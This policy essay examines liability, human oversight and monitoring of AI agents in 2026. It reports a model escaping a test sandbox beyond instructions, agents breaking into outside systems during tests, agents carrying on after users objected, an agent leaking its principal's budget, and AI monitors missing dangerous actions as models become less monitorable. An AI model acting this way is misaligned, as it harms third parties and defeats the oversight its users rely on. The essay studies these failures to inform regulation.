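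The clearest warning came slightly too late for the DRCF. By April Anthropic had published a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which reported "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", a good description of what happened in the following months. The assessment also covers the model's use inside Anthropic, so the company had considered that an agent could do harm there. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*, an early version that testers had told to escape from a closed environment went further than they had asked. A month later the six security agencies warned organisations that agents might bypass instructions to reach a goal.

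Other publications had covered agents' conduct and, to some extent, where it might occur. None warned that a safety test could harm unrelated companies. Anthropic had published more on the subject than most, but it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and offered no permitted way to succeed. A scan that drew on everything in print by March would have given agents' conduct a chapter instead of a sentence, but it would probably still have missed the break-ins.

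### How often older scans were right

This result is poor only if horizon scanning usually does better, and few people have measured how well it does. One of the best-known attempts comes from conservation. In 2009 a group of scientists and practitioners picked 15 little-known issues that might come to matter for the world's wildlife. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the list in *Ten Years On* and found that five of the issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely important. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged.

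One in three is a respectable rate for issues chosen because few people knew about them. But Sutherland led both the original scan and the review, and the term "moderate effect" leaves room for generous scoring. The review also follows up only the 15 issues on the list, so it doesn't measure how many important developments the group never listed, and a review of that kind would miss the break-ins of 2026.

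Health services can also measure what their scans miss, because new drugs and devices go through trials, which give scanners a list of candidates to check. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), Simpson, Hyde and colleagues evaluated the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre as if it were a medical test, comparing its predictions of which technologies would have a large impact with experts' opinions three to five years later.

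| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of important technologies that the centre had flagged | 71% |
| Share of unimportant ones that it had correctly passed over | 73% |
| Share of flagged technologies that proved important | 14% |
| Share of the others that proved unimportant | 98% |

These figures are consistent only if about 6 technologies in 100 proved important. The centre would then have flagged about 4 of those 6, along with about 25 that did not. The 98 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because someone who dismissed every technology would have been right 94 per cent of the time. The 71 per cent is based on only a handful of important technologies, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 92 per cent.

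A scanner that raises six false alarms for every real one can still be worth having if responding to an alarm takes little effort. A regulator can easily read the main developers' safety reports every few months, for example. But if every alarm led to new legislation, the same scanner would do a lot of damage. Neither study applies neatly to AI agents, because their possible misdeeds don't go through a set sequence of trials, and both studies allowed years for the warnings to come true.

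### Hindsight and a single year

Once people know what happened, they tend to find that someone foresaw it, because a long enough list of risks almost guarantees a match. Suppose a paper lists 15 risks, each with an independent one-in-five chance of making news within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96 per cent. The DRCF's sentence about technical constraints was one of a great many, and in March nothing marked it as the one to act on. The DRCF deserves some credit for it, but less than if it had put the point at the top of a short list.

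Hindsight also makes the misses look worse. It now seems obvious that an agent told to carry out tasks on random live websites would eventually submit a form it should have left alone. The engineers who set up that test apparently did not foresee this, even though they knew far more about the test than any regulator.

One year also provides very little evidence about how well a scanning method works. If a good method catches 70 per cent of important developments and a poor one catches 40 per cent, they miss 30 and 60 per cent respectively, so a single miss only doubles the odds that a regulator is using the poor one. The break-ins have too much in common to count as many separate misses. All four of Anthropic's came from exercises built by the same company and depended on the same kind of misconfiguration.

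Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Simpson and colleagues point out that a health service scans partly to control how new technologies spread, so a successful alert may make the technology look unimportant afterwards. If developers had responded to a 2025 scan by checking that their test environments were cut off from the internet, most of Anthropic's break-ins would not have happened, and a reviewer today might count the warning as a false alarm.

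## Who answers for a delegated action that causes harm

Suppose the cabinet firm's agent is negotiating for the 20,000 hinges and has read the firm's budget, which allows up to 45p each. The supplier's sales agent has offered 40p and would go down to 38p. The sales agent asks what price would close the deal today, and the firm's agent replies that it can approve anything up to 45p. The sales agent then withdraws its offer, asks for 45p and gets it. The firm pays £9,000 for hinges it could have bought for £7,600.

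The agent stayed within its spending limit and nobody hacked it. The purchasing manager sees an invoice that matches the budget, so she may never learn that the firm lost £1,400. At least four parties contributed to the loss.

### What each party controlled and could have known

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | That the model sometimes gives away confidential facts when asked | Test results, records of known faults, the exact model version |
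| System provider | The agent's tools, default permissions and standing instructions | That an agent able to read budgets and email suppliers may combine the two | Design documents, default settings, complaints from other customers |
| Deployer (the cabinet firm) | Whether the agent could open the budget, and which emails needed approval | That the file contained its price limit, and anything the provider had warned about | Permission settings, the manager's instruction, the provider's manual |
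| Supplier | What its sales agent asked, and how it used the answer | That buyers rarely reveal their limit on purpose | The sales agent's instructions, and its offers before and after the reply |

With good logs on both sides, an investigator could establish within an hour who sent which message. Proving that the leak caused the overpayment is harder, because the price might have risen anyway. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with people, so the firm could repeat the negotiation 100 times with the budget file and 100 times without it. If its agent paid an average of 44p with the file and 39p without, the leak probably cost about 5p a hinge, or £1,000 in total. But this test requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired, and the supplier's sales agent, which the supplier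 has no reason to lend.

An investigation like this would cost more than the £1,400 the firm lost, so the firm would probably drop the matter. If 5,000 firms using the same product each lost that much, the total would be £7 million. The system provider may be the only party that can see the pattern, because it can compare customers' logs, but it is also the party those customers would be most likely to sue.

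The supplier has the £1,400 but might not have to repay it, because a seller is normally free to use what a buyer tells it. English law can impose a duty of confidence on someone who receives plainly confidential information, but a court might well treat a figure volunteered in a negotiation as part of the bargaining. The firm would have a better case if the sales agent had obtained the figure by posing as the firm's finance director. Both points are inferences from ordinary legal rules, not from any decision about AI agents.

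### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and Kolt extends it to AI agents. Mohanty (2026), in a working paper also called *Governing AI Agents*, lists liability among the unresolved issues because there is no settled framework for dividing responsibility along the chain from developer to user.

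Better evidence would not solve this problem. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the hinges case, the answer is no for all four parties. The firm would have kept its £1,400 if the model had disclosed less, if the provider had separated budgets from email, if the firm had withheld the file, or if the supplier had ignored the answer. Since all four meet the test, a court or legislature needs another reason to choose among them.

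Kolt suggests considering who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Suppose the provider can change its default settings for £20,000, while its 5,000 customers would each spend £60 of staff time finding and fixing the problem alone, or £300,000 in total. That is a good reason to make the provider responsible. But the developer probably has the most money, and Kolt does not rank the two considerations. Ability to prevent the harm seems the better guide. If developers paid for every provider's careless settings, they would pass the cost on to careful providers too, and the careless ones would have little reason to improve.

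Liability is harder to divide when the two agents come from different developers. Srinivasan (2026) wants logs at every handoff between agents, identity standards that connect each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for allocating liability. Suppose a court blames the provider for half of the loss and the developers of the two models for a quarter each, and the provider has gone bankrupt. Under proportional liability, the cabinet firm recovers only £700. Under joint and several liability, it can recover the full £1,400 from either developer, which can then try to recover part of it from the other. Srinivasan's third option is to presume that the developer of the "orchestrating" agent is mainly responsible. This would suit cases where one agent assigns work to others, but neither agent was in charge in the hinge negotiation.

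### Kolt's comparison with human agents

A human buyer could also have leaked the limit, and firms have long experience of controlling human buyers. Kolt draws on that experience to analyse AI agents. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, delegates work to another whose knowledge or aims may differ. The common law of agency developed rules for such relationships, and Kolt uses them to understand the problem without claiming that software can legally be an agent.

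The first problem is information asymmetry. Before buying the product, the cabinet firm can't easily tell whether a general-purpose assistant negotiates well. Afterwards, an invoice for 45p looks the same whether the agent bargained hard or disclosed the firm's limit. A human agent must tell the principal important facts, including its own breaches of duty. Kolt would like AI agents to do the same, but it's unclear how anyone could establish what an AI agent "knows".

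The next problem is discretion. The manager asked for the best terms the agent could get and didn't mention the budget. Her instruction could not have covered everything, and an agent that needed complete instructions would be of little use. US agency law requires a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often, though every question takes up some of the time delegation was supposed to save.

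Loyalty requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first. The agent may not profit from the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal, or misuse confidential information. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought carefully about getting an agent to do what its principal wants and no more. It argues that they have thought much less about loyalty and about the third parties the agent deals with.

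In a review of Kolt's article for the online law journal Jotwell, the reviewer asks whether "loyalty" is the right word, or whether the trouble is sloppy prompts and bad programming. The reviewer is right about the leaked limit, because the agent gained nothing and favoured nobody; it had a file it didn't need. Loyalty describes the problem better if the system provider takes a commission from suppliers and designs the agent to prefer them. In that case, the provider is the disloyal party, and a duty to disclose the commission would help more than any change to the prompt.

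Firms control human buyers partly through pay. If the manager had received a tenth of any saving, keeping quiet about the limit would have earned her £140. Offering an AI agent the same bonus would achieve nothing, because it pursues whatever its developers trained it to pursue. Developers might be able to give an agent an interest in its own money, but Kolt warns that this would create the conflict between agent and principal that agency law tries to prevent.

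He adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, while human agents often fail because they lack motivation. That fits the leak better than the 2026 break-ins, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue. That bias looks more like the result of a badly designed incentive than a lack of skill. A model's nearest equivalent of pay is the reward it receives in training, which the developer sets long before the cabinet firm buys anything.

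Kolt thinks software agents are also harder to monitor because they may act very fast, on a very large scale and in ways nobody expected.

Sanctions work on people because they value their money, freedom and reputation. Dismissing a careless employee also warns the others. An AI agent has no savings to lose, and if a firm replaces it with another product built on the same model, the new agent may make the same mistake. Penalties can therefore change an agent's behaviour only if they fall on the companies that can alter the agent.

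### The dispute over developers' liability

There is disagreement over how much of the penalty should fall on the developer. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2 December), Rossini (2026) argues that essential gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts say US law may not cover rogue agents. European politicians are having a similar argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

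The July break-ins support Rossini's conclusion. The models were still in testing, so there was no deployer to sue, and the victims had no contract with the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would probably not have helped them either, because it compensates only individuals. The victims would have had to prove negligence or find another legal basis for a claim.

The main reply comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In July 2026 it published a non-binding legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the panel concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime.

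An example from healthcare shows how duties on deployers could be enough. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that an NHS trust can't escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, but may be able to claim a contribution from the developer afterwards. The patient can therefore sue the one organisation she has dealt with, and the trust has a reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

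The panel also considers that developers may be liable in some cases. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the panel's example of a tool that fails to interpret medical scans. The company that built the application may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to detect, and harmful. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream.

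According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel also thought that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. This avoids a bad incentive that Kolt describes. Agency law bases a principal's liability partly on how much control the principal has, so applying it directly to AI could reward companies for not controlling their agents.

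Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises his position as a case for targeted refinements, because the distinctive problems arise only in complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. The purchasing agent is surely a complex system.

Deployers' duties don't protect the cabinet firm, because it is both deployer and victim. It could sue the provider under their contract. But if it pays £600 a year for the software and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, it can recover at most £600 of its £1,400 loss, unless a court finds the cap unreasonable. A cabinet maker usually has to accept standard terms, although a large retailer could negotiate a higher cap. The firm probably has no contract with the developer, and a negligence claim would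 probably fail because the loss is purely financial, unless the developer had taken on responsibility towards the firm.

Contracts and deployers' duties therefore seem adequate when an agent injures an outsider, but not when it loses its own deployer's money or does damage during a test. New rules for developers could concentrate on the last two situations, and should not simply demand more of whoever builds the most specialised product. Under agency law, an agent with special skills must take more care, but Kolt worries that applying this rule to AI would lead wealthy developers to avoid specialised agents and leave that work to companies with less money for safety.

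### Does a published warning make harm foreseeable?

Kolt doubts that limiting negligence liability to foreseeable harm suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so unpredictable. English courts soften this limit somewhat by asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. For example, a provider could foresee that an agent might leak a price limit without foreseeing the sales agent's question that prompted the leak.

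No court appears to have decided whether a regulator's horizon scan can make a harm foreseeable. *AI Agents & Liability*, a position paper by AI researchers, argues that existing research can be mapped to categories of "foreseeable harms" in negligence law, but its argument is about research rather than official scans. Older English cases about other dangers offer some guidance.

In *Roe v. Minister of Health*, two patients became paralysed after receiving spinal anaesthetics in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. A textbook first warned of the danger in 1951. The Court of Appeal decided in 1954 that the hospital had not been negligent, because judges must not view a 1947 accident with "1954 spectacles". Lord Justice Denning added that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning could expect to be found negligent.

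A warning may also need to come with a practical remedy. Shipyard owners had known for decades that noise damaged workers' hearing. In *Thompson v. Smiths Shiprepairers*, decided in the 1980s, the judge held employers liable only from about 1963, when the government published the pamphlet *Noise and the Worker*. By then a reasonable employer could get both advice and suitable ear protection.

The following is inference from those two cases. The DRCF's single sentence about agents bypassing technical constraints would carry little weight against a cabinet maker, who had no reason to read it and would not have learned what to do from it. It would carry more weight against a company that sells agents, especially alongside the security agencies' guidance on restricting a purchasing agent's permissions. Kaptein and colleagues' paper of March 2026 describes almost the same leak as in the hinge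 negotiation and gives a way to stop it. A provider that sold an unprotected agent in December would struggle to argue that the leak was unforeseeable. The DRCF's disclaimer that its paper is not policy would make little difference, because a paper need not be policy to show what the provider could have known.

Firms don't automatically have to guard against every risk that a horizon scan lists. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck a woman outside the ground. Balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee the accident, but the House of Lords held that the risk was too small to require further precautions. A court in a case about an AI agent would likewise consider how probable and serious the harm was and how much it would have cost to prevent. Incident reports and forecasts would help the court more than scenarios, which can show only that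 someone had imagined the harm.

Financial firms have a stricter duty under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to monitor the results those customers get. It doesn't cover the hinge order, but it would cover a bank whose agent moves customers' savings between accounts. Because the FCA is a member of the DRCF, a bank could hardly tell it that nobody had foreseen a risk described in the DRCF's paper. This is also an inference, not a position the FCA has taken.

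### Whether liability discourages firms from looking

A firm that searches for faults in its agents creates evidence that it knew about any it finds. In *Stokes v. Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), an English judge held that employers must keep reasonably up to date with knowledge of risks, and that an employer who knows more than average may have to take more than average precautions. The duty to keep up to date encourages firms to look for faults, though the prospect of having to take extra precautions may discourage them.

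Suppose a provider can test its agent for £1,000. There is a one-in-five chance that the agent has a fault, which would cost customers £20,000 in total and which the provider could repair for £2,000. Testing and repairing any fault costs the provider £1,400 on average, and prevents an average loss of £4,000. Whether the provider runs the test depends on the liability rule:

| The provider must pay for | Average cost if it tests | Average cost if it doesn't |
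|---|---|---|
| Only faults it knew about | £1,400 | £0 |
| Faults it should have found | £1,400 | £4,000 |
| Faults it should have found, but customers can prove only one case in four | £1,400 | £1,000 |

Negligence law is supposed to work as in the second row, where testing is clearly cheaper. The third row is probably more realistic for AI agents, because the best evidence of what a provider should have known is often a test report, which won't exist if the provider never tested.

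Developers can weaken their own legal defence by publishing test results. Anthropic published its finding that Claude Mythos Preview would misbehave to complete difficult tasks, so it could hardly claim later that such behaviour was unforeseeable. A competitor that had never run the test, or had kept the results to itself, would be in a stronger position in court.

A published scan partly removes the advantage a provider gains from ignorance, because customers can use the scan to show what the provider should have known, even if they cannot see its internal files. This only works if the scan is specific and regulators make sure that the companies concerned have read it. Requiring tests also helps, and the Consumer Duty does this by requiring firms to monitor results.

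Companies may still hide their own near misses. US aviation regulators faced the same problem and decided not to fine or suspend pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program within ten days, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. A regulator of AI agents could similarly protect companies from fines if they promptly report their agents' mistakes, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

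## Whether people can supervise agents at their speed and scale

Most of the 2026 guidance on AI agents leaves dangerous decisions to a person, as UK data protection law does for some automated decisions. This assumes that the person has time to review each request, can tell good requests from bad ones, and will still be paying attention after fifty of them. We can check the first assumption with simple arithmetic. People did badly when researchers tested the other two in 2026.

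### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Form of supervision | In the hinge order | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | The manager clicks "allow" before each search, email and payment | Time for every request, and attention that doesn't fade |
| Approve only risky steps | Software lets the searches through and asks her about the payment | A filter that recognises risk, and enough background to judge a request out of the blue |
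| Watch and interrupt | She follows the agent's work on a screen and stops it if it goes wrong | Constant attention, quick reactions, and a stop button that works |
| Review afterwards | She reads the order and the action log the next morning | An accurate record, the skill to spot a mistake, and a way to undo it |

If the manager goes to lunch, an agent that needs her approval waits for her. An agent that she is only watching carries on.

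People still intervene fairly often in the work of most agents in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### How many reviewers a company would need

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and software refers 1 per cent of those actions to a person, who spends two minutes on each:

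1,000 × 200 × 0.01 × 2 minutes = 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours a day

That work would take more than eight full-time reviewers, even if they never took a break. The workload is proportional to the referral rate, so the company will want a lower rate, but a filter that refers fewer cases will also miss more of the cases that need review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off. Auto mode is software that checks the actions Anthropic's programming agent proposes. A quick first filter flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Auto mode blocks actions, but a company could use the same filters to refer them to reviewers instead. The table assumes that one action in 10,000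 is dangerous, or 20 a day.

| What the software refers | Referrals a day | Reviewers needed | Dangerous actions nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200,000 | 833 | None |
| Whatever the first filter flags | 17,000 | 71 | 1.3 a day |
| Whatever both filters flag | 820 | 3.4 | 3.4 a day |

Using both filters saves the company 67 reviewers and lets through about two more dangerous actions a day. If a reviewer costs £150 a day, this is worthwhile unless a missed action costs more than about £4,900 on average. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the true figures could be quite different.

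An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases and the other in 29.6 per cent.

These calculations also assume that reviewers stop every dangerous action they see.

### What people do when an agent asks for approval

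Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output unchecked, long before there were AI agents. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which an automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem. People who had the aid missed 41 per cent of the problems, compared with 3 per cent for people without it.

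Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

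The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check that lets its agent work for longer. Even so, a refusal rate of 5 per cent is so low that asking people to approve every step can hardly count as a safeguard.

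Many users had already stopped reading the prompts that asked them to approve commands. By June 2026, 5 per cent of command-line users of Claude Code had set it to run any command without asking, and another 43 per cent had set rules with almost the same effect.

Sending people fewer requests might therefore stop more harm. In the example above, 71 reviewers who each see 240 requests a day and refuse 5 per cent of the dangerous ones would together stop about one dangerous action a day. With both filters, one request in 50 is dangerous instead of one in 900. If this higher share kept three or four reviewers alert enough to refuse even 20 per cent of the dangerous requests, they would stop about three a day. Anthropic's experiment did not test this, but Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests that they look harder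 at a few large decisions than at many small ones.

### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code in real work. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretch between Claude starting work and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

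Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude but have switched from approving steps to watching and intervening. This is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions make it less reassuring. Users interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Someone who notices that an agent is stuck may not notice that it has opened the wrong database. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

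People were less involved in complex tasks, where they might have been most useful. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude Code partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, but an agent won't ask when it is mistakenly confident.

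Watching agents takes far more staff than approving selected steps. If the company's 1,000 agents work an eight-hour day, together they take about seven actions a second. A person watching ten agents would see a new action every 14 seconds, and the company would need 100 such people to watch them all.

Noticing a problem in time may not be enough either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collects incidents in which agents failed their users. Among the less autonomous agents, the most common way intervention failed was that the agent carried on, or went further, after the user objected, which happened in 25 of 42 cases.

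### Checking the finished work

A reviewer who waits until the agent has finished can take more time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used a coding agent on six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned all participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

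Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager couldn't have found the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. Better programmers found more defects, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

Those who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. These times cover a whole piece of work rather than one action, but they suggest that two minutes per referral is optimistic. At 10.8 minutes each, the company's 2,000 daily referrals would keep 45 reviewers busy.

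People were more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the failure and the defect. Eleven tasks are too few to show how quickly attention fades.

Reviewers in real projects also seem to become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4 per cent in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would make the higher approval rate reasonable. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because reviewers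 had more to do. That delay matters little for unreleased code, but a supplier could ship 20,000 wrong hinges in that time.

### What a better interface can do

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies six designs that regulators could require.

| Design | What it offers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
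| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | A step-by-step account, live or afterwards | The stated reasoning may not be the real one, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Transfer of control | A way to pause the agent or take over | The agent may be halfway through an action |
| Watch mode | The agent works on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, only while the user watches, and records less of what it sees | The user may be present but distracted |
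| Custom rules | The user decides which actions need approval | Rules can be ambiguous, or can switch off safeguards |
| Editable memory | The user can correct or delete what the agent has stored | Developers can hide the option deep in a menu |
| Sandbox display | The user can see whether the agent is in a closed environment, and whether that environment is still secure | A poor measure of security gives false comfort |

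Such rules have precedents. Several countries require marketing emails to include a one-click unsubscribe button. Feng and colleagues would start with the designs that developers have least commercial reason to provide, such as showing whether a sandbox is still secure. An inspector can easily check that a pause button works, but would find it harder to check that anyone would press it in time. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the six designs help people catch mistakes.

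*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests in three small studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. With only 12 people in each study, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The rise in confidence is still worrying, because a regulator that required clearer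 displays might make supervisors more easily satisfied.

### Judging outcomes instead of steps

Firms told the DRCF that monitoring every step is impractical when several agents make decisions together. They suggested that oversight focus on outputs and outcomes, in proportion to the risk. Anthropic also advises governments not to require approval of every action. It expects such a requirement to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The firms and Anthropic have an interest in lighter rules, but the evidence on approval prompts supports them.

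Checking outcomes also takes fewer people. If an order takes ten actions, the company's agents place 20,000 orders a day. Four or five reviewers could examine a random sample of 200 a day, spending ten minutes on each. If 2 per cent of all orders were faulty, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. But if one order in 10,000 were disastrous, the reviewers would come across one only about once every 50 days.

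The main objection to judging outcomes is that the money would be gone by then. Nobody can take back a price limit that a supplier has seen, and the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only after 81 days. Someone or something has to intervene before an irreversible act.

A company could require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, a company running a thousand agents would need fewer than seven reviewers. However, nearly half of the sampled actions were software engineering, where people can undo most changes. If two of the six steps in a hinge order are emailing a supplier and making a payment, a third of the agent's actions are irreversible. A thousand such agents would need nearly 280 reviewers.

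A purchasing firm would do better to have its manager approve a plan, such as paying one of three named suppliers up to £9,000 after delivery, and let the payment system enforce it. The manager would then make one decision per order, and people seem to take that kind of decision seriously. This doesn't work for every decision. Where data protection law requires human involvement, the DRCF says this involvement must not be "tokenistic", and a reviewer who has stopped reading would probably fail that test.

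### AI systems that monitor agents

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and it did as well late in a session as early on. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have blocked just under 90 per cent. Anthropic has since made the check the default for many of its customers. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes how OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can also pass approvals to a second agent.

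The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the checking model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

The 17 per cent miss rate on real cases is more sobering than the 11 per cent in the experiment. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A monitor has to infer what the user meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

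AI monitors may also become less effective as agents improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls an agent "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. A monitor usually reads the agent's actions, the reasoning text in which it plans them, or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight was likely to change, and AISI warned that its foundations would probably erode unless someone intervened. AISI then tracked the properties that this oversight depends on in new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

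AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core safeguard. But a monitor that catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands from today's agents may catch a smaller share from next year's, and a company would not find out by counting alerts, because a failing monitor raises fewer of them. Airports test their X-ray screeners by adding images of fake weapons to pictures of real bags. A company could test its monitors and reviewers the same way, by planting harmless requests that look dangerous and recording how many get through.

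## Whether monitoring will be in place and acted on in time

A company that tests its monitors learns how often they fail, but nobody else does unless the company publishes the result or is required to report it. Monitoring may not need a forecast, but it has to be running before something goes wrong, and somebody has to act on what it records.

### What agent makers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of what companies reveal about their agents. It covers 30 general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that anyone could use without programming skills and that either attracted a lot of public interest or came from a major company. Twelve are chat assistants, five work mainly through a web browser or screen, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each agent, researchers filled in 45 fields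 on subjects such as monitoring, approval and safety testing, and a second researcher checked the entries. They used only information that was public by 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents. They invited the companies to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents.

| What the researchers could find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
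| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| Any results from the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 were empty. Business platforms did worst, with 66 per cent of their safety fields empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants. This is bad for the cabinet firm, whose purchasing agent probably runs on a business platform. For HubSpot's platform, the researchers learned that an outside company had tried to break into the system, but not what methods it used or whether it succeeded.

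An empty field doesn't prove that a company skipped testing, since it may test its agents privately, but a deployer choosing between two products can't tell whether it did. A shortage of good tests may also be part of the problem. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) argue in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing methods suit agents poorly, because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals.

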